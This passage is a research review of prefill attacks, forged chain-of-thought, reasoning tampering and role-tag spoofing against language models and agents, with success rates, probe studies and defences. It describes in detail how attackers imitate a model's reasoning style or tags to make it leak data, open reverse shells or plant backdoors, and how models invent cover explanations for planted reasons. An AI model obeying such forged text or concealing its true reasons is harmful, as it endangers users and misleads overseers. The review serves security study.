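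In a second set of tests, the attacker closed the reasoning stage before it began and put the prefill in the answer. The success rate of the best single kind of prefill fell from 96.1% to 66.5% for DeepSeek-R1 but rose from 55.3% to 89.4% for Qwen3 14B. This suggests that counting the reasoning doesn't inflate every result. However, closing the reasoning stage also prevents the model from thinking about whether to refuse, which may itself affect the rates. Newer Qwen models largely ignored the attempt to close it and reasoned anyway.

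That thinking can make a large difference. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model usually went on to explain briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused, which kept the any-kind rate to 25%. The rate was at least 99% for both sizes of gpt-oss when they left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer instead.

Even without a prefill, emptying the reasoning raised the larger model's rate from 0.6% to 29.6% over 115 plain requests. The model's resistance evidently depends on a safety check in its reasoning, and an attacker who controls the reasoning can delete that check.

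The attacker can also forge the model's reasoning. Struppek and colleagues wrote a prefill that imitated gpt-oss's safety assessment but concluded that the request was acceptable. This kind of prefill alone succeeded on 92.2% of requests and produced longer answers than the general-purpose prefills. A similar imitation of Qwen3-Next Thinking's reasoning succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best general-purpose kind. Its success rate rose to 83.8% when the attacker also cut the reasoning short. The researchers did little to refine these forgeries, so the newest reasoning models, which resisted better, may lose that advantage against an attacker who studies them.

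### Does a prefilled model become less capable?

A harmful answer is less useful if the attack also makes the model less capable. Struppek and colleagues measured this by adding prefills to harmless mathematics problems. gpt-oss-120b solved 96.2% of them with its reasoning intact and no prefill. With the reasoning left empty, nearly all the kinds of prefill lowered that score by between 10 and 54 percentage points. Imitating a system message, which was the most effective attack on average, lowered it by 17 points, and fake citations lowered it by 38.

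Most of this loss probably comes from skipping the reasoning. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing except under prefills that garbled the text, and gpt-oss lost only 4.8 points under the forged safety assessment, which left it able to reason. An attacker who wants facts the model already knows may not care about the loss. It would matter more for requests that need several steps of technical work, but the study did not test those.

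An attacker who tries every prefill on the original models succeeds about as often as one who uses uncensored versions of them. With five tries per request, the uncensored versions succeeded on 78.2% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

The quality of the answers differed more. Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare the best answers from each approach for clarity, completeness and depth. For gpt-oss-120b, it preferred the prefilled model's answer 86.9% of the time. For Qwen3-Next, it preferred the uncensored model's answer 85.8% of the time for the Instruct version and 92.2% for the Thinking version. The researchers call the comparison preliminary, and the best prefilled answers seem to have been chosen from many more attempts. Still, the result weakens the argument that prefills add nothing once an uncensored version exists,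 because at least for gpt-oss, a prefill may give an attacker a better answer without the need to find or make an edited model.

### Are prefills stronger than optimised attacks?

Older optimised attacks exploit the same weakness indirectly. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string to add to the user's message that makes an affirmative opening as likely as possible, whereas a prefill guarantees that opening without any search.

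In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) compared prefilling with GCG on 100 harmful requests. They used three simple prefills that differed only in wording and formatting, and counted a request as a success if any of the three worked. The prefills succeeded on 22% of requests with Gemma 7B, 90% with Llama 3.1 8B and 99% with Qwen3 8B. GCG did about as well as no attack on Gemma and Llama. The prefill experiment took roughly 7 hours on a high-end graphics processor for all three models, compared with about 64 hours for GCG.

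The gap might have been much smaller with a better implementation of GCG. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis acknowledge that theirs was weak, and published success rates for GCG on one older model range from under 24% to 88%. A better implementation would still have needed more compute than prefilling, so they consider prefills the more pressing threat.

They also combined the methods by running the search on a string placed inside the model's reply. This hybrid, which they call sockpuppetting, beat the ordinary optimised attack by up to 64 percentage points when a single string had to work for many requests. Much of that advantage came from optimising for a slightly different affirmative phrase. When the researchers gave the ordinary attack the same target, it matched or nearly matched the hybrid on Gemma and Llama. Placing the string in the reply still gave a clear lead only on Qwen.

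Qwen was the least likely of the three models to comply with a plain harmful request but the most likely to comply after a prefill. A high refusal rate in ordinary testing is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist this attack. The researchers have no firm explanation for why Gemma resisted best. A possible clue is that it often went along with the prefilled opening and then abruptly refused, sometimes making the reply incoherent.

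## Do models follow edited reasoning, and do they notice the edit?

Some reasoning models resist prefills by reasoning about the request first, and Struppek and colleagues bypassed this defense by forging that reasoning. Their tests used harmful requests, so an attack could have succeeded because of the forged reasoning or because of weak refusal training. Experiments with harmless questions distinguish between these two explanations.

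In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models for short lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of the 50 questions, one item almost always appeared in the answer, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. They inserted a thought into the model's reasoning that it should leave that item out, then let the model finish reasoning and answer. Some of these thoughts included a plausible reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Others included an extreme reason, for example that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

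The researchers sampled 100 answers per question for each model and condition. The table shows how often the expected item still appeared:

| Model | No edit | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

Oddly, DeepSeek-R1 complied more when the added thoughts expressed hatred of humans than when they gave a plausible reason. The wording may explain this. The extreme thoughts used "must" where the plausible ones used "should", and they ended by repeating the order in capital letters. The models may have followed the forceful instruction without giving much weight to the reason.

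These questions also made it easy to comply, because a list of great scientists has no correct answer, and a model that drops Einstein makes no error it could later discover. The effect was weaker for longer lists. In a smaller test with ten questions per list length, the expected item stayed in 48% of eight-item lists despite a plausible reason to leave it out, compared with 35% of five-item lists.

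### Models often recover from a wrong step

Models resist edits much better when a question has a right answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, took nine open models' correct solutions to problems in mathematics, science and logic. They cut each solution at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, changed the last step before the cut, and had the same model continue.

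The researchers tested seven kinds of edit. Three were hostile: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the start of a train of thought on an unrelated subject. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The last two should have been harmless. One had another model write the next step, and the other paraphrased all the reasoning so far. For each edited solution, the researchers sampled eight continuations and called the model robust if at least five reached the right answer.

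By this measure, the models recovered almost every time in most conditions. Small models recovered less often, as did models whose reasoning was edited near the start. Recovery often began with a short expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Paraphrasing tended to remove these expressions and lowered accuracy, even though it kept the content. Recovering from noise and hostile edits sometimes made the reasoning more than three times as long.

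An attacker would probably do better than these figures suggest. The study used only problems that all nine models had already solved. Except when it paraphrased, it changed only one step and left the correct earlier steps in place, whereas a real attacker could replace the whole trace. Von Recum and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yang and colleagues that reasoning models struggle to recover when the beginning of their reasoning is misleading.

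The end of the trace may be another weak point. *Process or Result?* (2025) reports that tampering with the final tokens can make reasoning models ignore the correct steps before them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the high recovery rates, because in the recovery tests the model kept reasoning after the edit and could find the mistake. When a false result comes at the very end, the model has little or no reasoning left in which to check it.

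### A right answer does not show that the model caught the error

A model can reach the right answer after a planted error either because it corrected the error or because it never used that step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore sorts responses into three types. In one of its examples, the reasoning correctly describes mitochondria until an edit inserts the claim that the Golgi apparatus produces the cell's energy. The model might keep discussing mitochondria without mentioning the false claim (bypass), point out the mistake (self-correction), or follow it to the wrong answer (propagation).

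*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also finds that models often answer correctly after planted errors, and it includes a test to distinguish bypass from recovery. The test hides the original question, so the model has only the corrupted reasoning to work from. If the model still answers correctly, it must have got the answer from the trace. A model that had been ignoring the trace will probably fail.

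In 2023, before today's reasoning models, Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into chains of thought, had the model rewrite the rest, and checked whether the answer changed. According to Hao and colleagues, the models in that study sometimes disregarded the reasoning entirely.

*When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) measured how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning by intervening inside the network. It replaced the numbers representing the reasoning tokens with matching numbers from a run that had no reasoning, then checked how much the probability of the answer changed. The probability often changed very little, especially on question answering, although a short stretch of the reasoning mattered in some arithmetic and logic problems. These were pilot experiments on small sets of problems.

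The subtitle of *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, "Task Difficulty Shapes the Causal Role of Chain-of-Thought", suggests how these results fit together. Edits should have little effect when a model could answer without reasoning, and more when it needs the reasoning to get its answer, as gpt-oss seems to when it decides whether to refuse.

### Do models report the planted reason?

Someone who suspects tampering could ask the model to explain its answer. Hao and colleagues tested this by asking "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" and equivalent questions. They counted a response as a disclosure only if the model restated the planted reason as its own.

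| Model | Disclosed a plausible reason | Disclosed an extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The models usually invented a respectable reason, such as a wish to include more fields of science, instead of giving the planted one. The rates may be somewhat too low because the strict definition excludes vague admissions, and because the researchers seem to have asked the question after every edited run, even when Einstein was still on the list and there was nothing to explain. The second problem would affect DeepSeek-R1 most, since it resisted the edit most often.

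Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment and looked for signs of it inside Qwen3-8B. While the model gave its invented explanations, its internal activity correlated with a direction associated with sycophancy, by up to 0.56 depending on the item. This is weak evidence of intent to conceal, because any polite explanation to a user might produce similar activity.

They also asked DeepSeek-R1 about the most important American presidents, placing the same text in three different locations. The model left Lincoln off the list each time. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user and said so when asked. When it was in the system prompt, the model's reasoning referred to "the assistant's think section", as if the notes belonged to somebody else. The model continued the text as its own decision only when the researchers put it in the reasoning.

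The comparison shows how much position matters, but it covers only one question, and the planted text was worded as the model's "own decision". The system prompt also told the model that its reasoning was private, so withholding the reason from the user may have looked like the expected behaviour.

Small models can invent false histories even without that encouragement. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) injected the concept of antibiotics into a 7-billion-parameter model while it was writing a haiku about a quark. Although a warning had named the true topic, the model reasoned that the user had first asked about a quark and then corrected the request to antibiotics, which the user had not done. An investigator who read only this reasoning would get a coherent but false account of the conversation.

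### Most models don't recognise the edit

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models notice obvious tampering by replacing every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated noun as the model was writing it. The test covered 19 open models, 100 factual questions and 101 replacements. In one run that replaced "the" with "canoe", Gemma 4 31B named the capital of Australia as "Canoeberra" before correcting itself to Canberra.

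Three language models judged the replies by majority vote. In 1% to 46% of replies, depending on the model tested, the model remarked that a word was out of place, and in 12% to 48% it still gave the right answer. Most replies became incoherent or fixated on the strange word. Fewer than 0.1% stated that one word had replaced another. When a model explained the oddity, it usually attributed it to a typo, a joke of its own, or a mistake in the user's question.

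Cetoli also measured how surprising each model found the text it produced after a swap. The surprisal of a token $x_t$ is

$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

which is large when the model had given that token a low probability. Average surprisal over the next eight tokens rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The size of the rise did not predict how often a model commented. gpt-oss-20b had the largest rise but remarked on the odd word in only 13% of replies.

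A stray noun makes any text harder to predict, so the rise in surprisal does not mean that the models detected the tampering. The test also gave them little chance to explain the problem, because the swaps continued throughout the reply. If a model had written "the" to name the missing word, that would have been replaced too.

Edits to reasoning are usually less obvious. In an informal 2025 study, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, Cywiński and colleagues edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on mathematics problems. The models rarely flagged the changes, though they were more likely to notice an edit that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. This account comes from *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which extended the study to four open models and six kinds of edit.

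Napa and colleagues edited half of the traces, so guessing whether a trace had been edited would give 50% accuracy. They told the models in advance that someone might have edited the traces. The models usually did slightly better than chance, but often not by a statistically significant margin. On two of the three sets of questions, most results were no better than chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. In early tests without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

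The models were also about as good at detecting edits to another model's reasoning as edits to their own. This suggests that when they do detect an edit, they do so because the text is strange, not because they are especially familiar with their own reasoning.

In a separate test, Napa and colleagues told each model what kind of edit they had made and asked where it was. The models found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but found deleted or paraphrased steps only a few percent of the time. An attacker has no reason to insert irrelevant text, however, and when the researchers inserted a step that was on topic but did not follow from the one before, the models' accuracy in judging whether an edit had occurred fell well below chance.

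Recent models are much better at a related task, finding the first mistake in a written chain of reasoning. von Recum and colleagues gave them a standard test of this with five kinds of problem, and OpenAI's o3 scored between 64% and 92%. A model can check whether a step is correct using only the problem and the reasoning, but to identify who wrote the step it would need some record of its own past output, or at least a good sense of what it would have written.

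### Noticing an edit and resisting it

The most detailed study of this question, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, scores detection and resistance separately. It uses trivial preferences so that safety training does not distort the results. If someone inserted a plan for world domination, a model might reject it because it was harmful, without detecting that someone else had written it.

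The researchers collected 1,527 questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and worded each one seven ways. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it made the same choice all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then planted text favouring the other option in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of its reply, or in a complete earlier reply, which the user followed with a request for a final answer.

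A model resisted if it ended up away from the planted position. To measure detection, the researchers asked afterwards whether any of the model's earlier text had come from someone else. They report balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching edits and to leaving genuine text alone:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of edits flagged} + \text{share of genuine replies cleared}\right).$$

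Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% at detecting edited reasoning, where guessing gives 50%. The score is the average of two rates: the share of edits flagged and the share of genuine replies left unflagged. Claude never flagged a genuine reply, so it must have flagged about 35% of the edits. It resisted 48.6% of the edits. Four of the eight models tested, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, flagged almost nothing.

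For edited reasoning, Opus 4.5's responses divide like this, with the rounded figures worked out from the totals:

| | Resisted the edit | Followed the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged it afterwards | about 24% | 11% |
| Did not flag it | 25% | about 40% |

In about half of the cases where the model resisted the edit, it therefore did so without flagging it. It often reconsidered, with a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection", and returned to its usual preference. When the researchers wrote the opening of the reply instead, Opus 4.5 flagged the edit but still followed it in 28% of cases, and resisted without flagging it in 12%.

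Across all models and conditions, detecting an edit and resisting it had a correlation of only 0.08. The two may be more closely related than this suggests, because the figure includes control cases where the planted text supported the model's existing preference, so resisting would have meant abandoning its own view. In the table above, Opus 4.5 flagged about 49% of the edits it resisted but only 22% of those it followed.

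Even there, detection may not have caused the resistance, because the model answered before it was asked about the edit. If it reversed itself halfway through a reply, the visible contradiction could then have helped it detect the edit. When Opus 4.5 detected edits to an earlier reply, half of its explanations cited such a contradiction.

Warning the model beforehand gives better evidence that awareness helps. A system prompt saying that someone might have inserted text raised Opus 4.5's resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the edit was. But when the earlier reply was genuine, the warning raised the rate at which the model abandoned its own answer from 1% to 12%.

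### What gives the edit away?

Detection also depends on how the model is asked. Opus 4.5 did worse when the question didn't mention a prefill attack, and better when it could reason before answering or when the question listed signs to look for. With the strongest prompting, it flagged 95% of the edits to its reasoning.

That figure is weaker evidence about real reasoning traces than it seems. Claude's API does not let users write the model's hidden reasoning, so the researchers opened a block marked as thinking inside the visible reply. Opus 4.5 rarely writes such a block when answering a casual question. When it caught one of these edits, its explanation cited an unusual format or structure 97% of the time, almost always because of the visible tag. The model would not have that clue on a service that accepts edited reasoning in the proper field.

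Models detected edits to their visible replies mainly by writing style. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, other models reworded the planted text without changing its argument. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but had no measurable effect on Gemini 3 Flash. It had little consistent effect on whether models resisted the text, which depended mostly on whether the text went against their preferences. An attacker who imitates the target's style might therefore avoid detection without making the text more persuasive.

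Longer and more realistic records contain clues unrelated to authorship. In one test, the evaluation software added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that it had not written the messages, and its answers changed substantially once the researchers removed the tags.

Some models also judged authorship partly by whether the work succeeded. On records of software repairs, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim successful repairs as their own than failed ones. A model that denies writing failed repairs will appear good at detecting text it didn't write if that text contains more failures. Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of nearly all the records, including most of its own successful repairs.

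The same problem affects a more dramatic result, in which Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of planted records that showed an AI behaving badly. The researchers had no records of the model behaving that way of its own accord, so nobody can tell how often it would have disowned those too.

To remove these clues, the researchers gave 14 models the same conversations, either intact or with one of the assistant's turns replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, giving a replaced turn a higher suspicion score than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the researchers didn't mention tampering and just asked the models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever objected.

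### A signal the model does not report

A model's predictions contain information about authorship that its replies leave out. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain a model was about each next token, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost sure what comes next. The researchers had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then gave every answer to every model. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

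The gap between a model's own text and other models' text was about 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with around 70 billion parameters, and close to zero in models with around 2 billion. Llama 3.1 70B showed no gap before its chat training. The gap seems to arise partly because a model's own text is rarely surprising to it, and low surprise makes its next predictions more confident. Artificially strengthening the internal signal for surprise increased the model's uncertainty.

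Llama 3.1 70B could also report some prefills when asked, but it seems to do this in another way. In one case, the prompt asked the model to think of any food, and the researchers started its reply with "Haggis is". They tested five subjects in which the model reliably recognised such an opening as not its own. They then replaced the cached numbers for the user's message with those from a prompt that asked directly about the prefilled item, such as haggis. The probability that the model would report a prefill fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth.

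The model appears to form a plan while reading the request and to compare the reply with that plan when asked. The cached numbers' effect on the verdict came entirely from the part that did not correspond to surprise and entropy. The experiment also shows that someone who can edit the cache could switch off this kind of detection.

Something similar holds for mistakes in reasoning. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity to predict whether a reasoning trace was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect trace, it ranked the correct one higher about 95% of the time. Yet the models rated their confidence in the incorrect traces at 4.55 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.87 for the correct ones. The researchers could not use the classifier's signal to repair the errors. The errors were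 the models' own, so the classifier might do worse on planted ones.

### Could noticing work as a defence?

G. and Lindsey suggest that this sensitivity could be used to defend against prefill jailbreaks. The most practical version would probably have the company running the model check for tampering, rather than rely on the model to object. The company could measure entropy or internal activity directly, or ask the detection question on a private copy of the conversation, and stop the reply if the result looked suspicious. No one in these studies built and tested such a system against attackers.

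False alarms could be a serious problem, even for Opus 4.5. If each of its 652 questions supplied one genuine reply and it flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. If attackers tampered with one in every 1,000 replies, then out of 100,000 replies the model would catch about 35 of the 100 edited ones and might wrongly flag 500 genuine ones. With stronger prompting, the model would catch more edits, but the effect of the advance warning suggests that it could also become more suspicious of its own work.

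Repeated tries help an attacker here too. Even if a check catches 95% of edits, at least one of 45 independent attempts gets through about 90% of the time. A provider could make this harder by blocking accounts after a few alarms, but someone running an open model themselves can leave out the check, or delete the word "wait" when the model writes it.

Even a perfect detector would show only that someone other than the model wrote the text. A service that stopped whenever it detected such text would also block legitimate uses of prefills and shortened histories. For harmful requests, the provider cares more about whether the model refuses to continue, but these experiments measured resistance mainly on questions such as how indie games compare with blockbusters.

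The idea is more promising when an outsider tampers with a user's agent, because the user would welcome even an unreliable warning. But the agent would have to warn the user without being asked, and nearly all the models failed to do that. A provider that has kept its own copy of what the model wrote can check for edits more reliably by comparing the two texts.

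## Can outsiders pass off their own text as the model's reasoning?

Someone who can't edit a model's reasoning can still imitate it in text the model will read, such as a chat message or web page. Role tags are meant to keep the model from mistaking this text for its own reasoning. In Hao and colleagues' one-question test, DeepSeek-R1 recognised that an instruction planted in the user's message came from the user. But when Ye and colleagues tried forged reasoning on hundreds of harmful requests, it often worked even inside the wrong tags.

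The attack needs no special access. A helper model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the harmful request and samples of the target model's real reasoning, then writes a passage in the same style that concludes the request is allowed, usually because of an invented policy. The attacker sends the passage and the request together in one ordinary message, without retrying. Some of the target models hide their reasoning from users, so the researchers collected samples by getting these models to include some of it in their visible replies.

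Ye and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to six OpenAI models, which complied with at most 4% of them without forged reasoning. Forged reasoning raised the success rate to more than 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% on three versions of GPT-5. The average across the six models was about 60%. The same attack also worked on models from other developers, with success rates of 92% on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi K2 and 74% on MiniMax-M2.

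In a second test, the attacker could only write on a web page. A user asked an agent to summarise a Wikipedia article and warned it not to run malicious commands from the page. The page contained a hidden command to upload a file of passwords and keys from the user's machine. The command alone led to an attempted upload in 0–2% of runs on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding a paragraph of forged reasoning that justified the upload raised the rate to 56–70% on all the models.

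### Style matters more than the argument

Forged reasoning succeeded almost as often when its argument was ridiculous, which suggests that the models weren't evaluating the argument. Ye and colleagues wrote forgeries that allowed the request because the user was wearing a green shirt, had a lucky coin or owned a dog. These succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications.

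They then had the helper model rewrite the original forgeries in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the target's typical reasoning style. Success fell from 61% to 10%. Rewriting can accidentally weaken an argument, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop, since the green shirt result showed that the quality of the argument hardly mattered.

To see what was happening inside the models, the researchers built what they call role probes. A role probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers $h_t$ representing a token $t$ and estimates which role the token belongs to:

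$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'}}}.$$

Here $r$ is one of five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool), and training sets the weights $w_r$ and $b_r$. The researchers trained the probe on 250 passages of ordinary text, mostly from the web, and placed each passage inside the tags of every role in turn. Because the words were the same for every role, the probe could learn only how the tags changed the model's internal numbers. If they had used real conversations, the probe could have learned to recognize roles from the text itself, for example because questions usually come from users and reasoning has a distinctive style.

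They then tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes in gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning on average with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, the same text still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it responded to style, which suggests that the model represents tags and style in much the same way.

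That was a single conversation, but larger tests gave similar results. Across 200 conversations and four open models, text written by users scored between 76% and 88% as user text, even when it was inside tool tags. Across the 313 attacks on gpt-oss-20b, forged reasoning scored 79% as reasoning, while the model's own reasoning scored 68%.

The probe also helps to show which features of the style matter:

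| Change to the forged reasoning | Score as reasoning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replaced "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Replaced the phrase "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| Turned clipped fragments into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| Removed all of the style | 20% | 10% |

Ye and colleagues present these as results for gpt-oss-20b, although that model's success rate in the main test was above 80%. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the rates themselves. Some cues are tiny. This model's reasoning begins with no space before the first word, so an opening "The" is a different token from a "The" that follows a space. Only the version without the space strongly raised the score.

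### Does the probe's score predict whether an attack will work?

Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attacks by how strongly the forged text scored as reasoning. Attacks in the lowest-scoring group succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the highest 90%. But half of the attacks were rewritten versions that the researchers already knew to be weak, so some of the trend reflects the gap between those versions and the rest.

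Another experiment is more convincing because it used the same command throughout. The researchers put the command to upload the user's secrets inside 212 different wrappers. Some stated that the text came from the user or a tool, and others copied the tags of other models. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role the wrapper claimed. In their regression, a rise of 10 percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

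Ye and colleagues call this failure role confusion and argue that it explains prompt injection in general. The evidence is strong for the models they probed, which had 20 to 120 billion parameters. But role confusion may not explain prompt injection in every model, since later studies found some that depend much more on tags.

### Copying the target's own voice

In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested forged reasoning on newer open models, with and without reasoning tags around it. Their first study had 6,000 trials of one message each. The system prompt contained a fictional bank's database of 150 customers and an instruction not to share personal details. The message contained a short forged thought, such as a claim that the model had already verified the user's identity, followed by a request for the data.

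Most attempts failed, though tags raised the success rate from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 9.8% to 13.5% on Qwen3.8-27B. They made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The researchers deliberately did not match the fake thoughts to any model's style, and some read more like notices from an administrator than like reasoning, so the low rates are compatible with Ye and colleagues' results.

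The second study put agents on an isolated network and asked them to summarise a business document. Text hidden in the document tried to get the agent to do one of two things. One was to open a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outside computer run commands on the agent's machine, so that the attacker could read secrets there. The other was to insert a backdoor into a software project and upload the altered code. Some versions of the text used the target's own reasoning voice, some used the other model's voice, and some gave instructions in the style of a user. There were 1,200 runs in all, 50 for each condition:

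| Target and task | Own voice, tags | Own voice, no tags | Other model's voice, tags | Other model's voice, no tags | User style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, reverse shell | 42% | 8% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | 50% | 10% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, reverse shell | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, backdoor | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The user-style text failed in all 400 of its runs. The agents usually warned the user about it, and they left it out of their final reply in at most 18% of runs in any condition. They were much more likely to fail to mention forged reasoning. In the reverse shell task, GLM-5.2 never mentioned the tagged forgery written in its own voice.

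Illendula and colleagues conclude that tags suppress these warnings. The effect was clearest when GLM-5.2 read MiniMax's voice in the reverse shell task. It failed to mention the text in 92% of runs with tags and 22% without. But the effect is not consistent. When MiniMax-M2.5 read GLM's voice, it failed to mention the text slightly less often with tags than without. A missing warning also doesn't mean that the attack worked, because the agent may have ignored the text and continued with the summary.

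The biggest limitation of this study, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it did not separate the effect of the text's voice from the effect of the plan it contained. They produced the text in the model's own voice by openly asking the model to carry out the malicious tasks and copying its reasoning. That text included the model's own plan, while the user-style version described the task as a security exercise. MiniMax-M2.5 may have followed its own reasoning because the style was familiar, because the plan suited it, or both. A better test would express the same plan in different voices, as Ye and colleagues did when they rewrote their forgeries.

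The two halves of the study also used different models and goals, so their success rates are not comparable. And the attacker had to know which model the agent was running.

### Forging the tags themselves

An attacker can also copy the tags that mark other roles. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) planted malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tools and wrapped them in imitations of the tags for system and user messages. This raised the attack's average success rate across the models from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark. The success rate on InjecAgent reached 52.33% with a fake conversation in which the assistant gradually agreed to the attacker's request.

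Adding a forged reasoning block to the fake messages had mixed results. On InjecAgent, it raised the attack's success rate against GLM-4.5 from 57.3% to 69.3%, but on AgentDojo it slightly lowered the rate against gpt-oss-120b, from 51.4% to 48.6%. The block contained only a word of agreement, so these results are weak evidence about full forged reasoning. They do show that an attacker can get most of the effect by imitating the user instead of the model.

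Attackers don't need to know a model's exact tags. The developers of closed models keep their tags secret, but using the tags of the open Qwen3 model raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 27.3% for GPT-4o and from 8.2% to 33.2% for Grok-3. The Qwen3 tags had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Are newer closed models still vulnerable?

The closest thing to a replication on closed models is a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, including GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 family. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

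Of the 27 strategies they identified, fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of 13,878 attempts, and it was among the three best against GPT, Claude and open models. But the next strategy succeeded 4.1% of the time, and the average over all attempts was about 3.2%. Contestants also typically combined about four strategies in one attempt, so the 4.3% isn't due to fake reasoning alone. Most of the models had their own reasoning switched off, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the strategy would work as well with it on.

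Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested even newer models, but forged user messages instead of reasoning. They planted a fake assistant reply in a tool result, followed by a fake new user request. To account for tasks the model would refuse anyway, they also measured how often it carried out the same task when the real user asked. GPT-5.4 complied with 49.8% of real requests and 47.8% of fake ones. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 28.6% and 29.7%. The most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.8, complied with fake requests about 63% as often as with real ones.

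This setup favoured the attacker because the software passed on the planted text without changing its punctuation. In the benchmark's standard format, which does change the punctuation, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Opus 5. The researchers then switched to another common format and adapted the attack, and it worked on both models again.

They also asked models directly whether a passage had come from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong when only the content was misleading, but fake tags around random text fooled it. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake tags. So style does not always outweigh structure, although Ye and colleagues' results might suggest that it does. An attacker who doesn't know which cue a model uses can forge both.

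### Can software remove the tags?

One defence is to strip outside text of anything that looks like a role tag. Removing the reasoning tags would have cut the best attack's success rate against MiniMax-M2.5 from 50% to 10%. Illendula and colleagues still call tag stripping unreliable because the attack sometimes works without tags.

They also warn that stripping can move leaks into the reasoning, where a filter on the final reply would miss them. Their figures support this for only one of the two models they cite. Without tags, leaks that appeared only in the reasoning rose from about 18 to 33 per 1,000 trials on Qwen3.8-27B, but fell from about 19 to 11 on GLM-5.3-Flash.

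Simple filters are also easy to avoid. Chang and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the characters in their forged tags so that a filter looking for exact matches would miss them. The attacks still worked better with these altered tags than with the same text and no tags.

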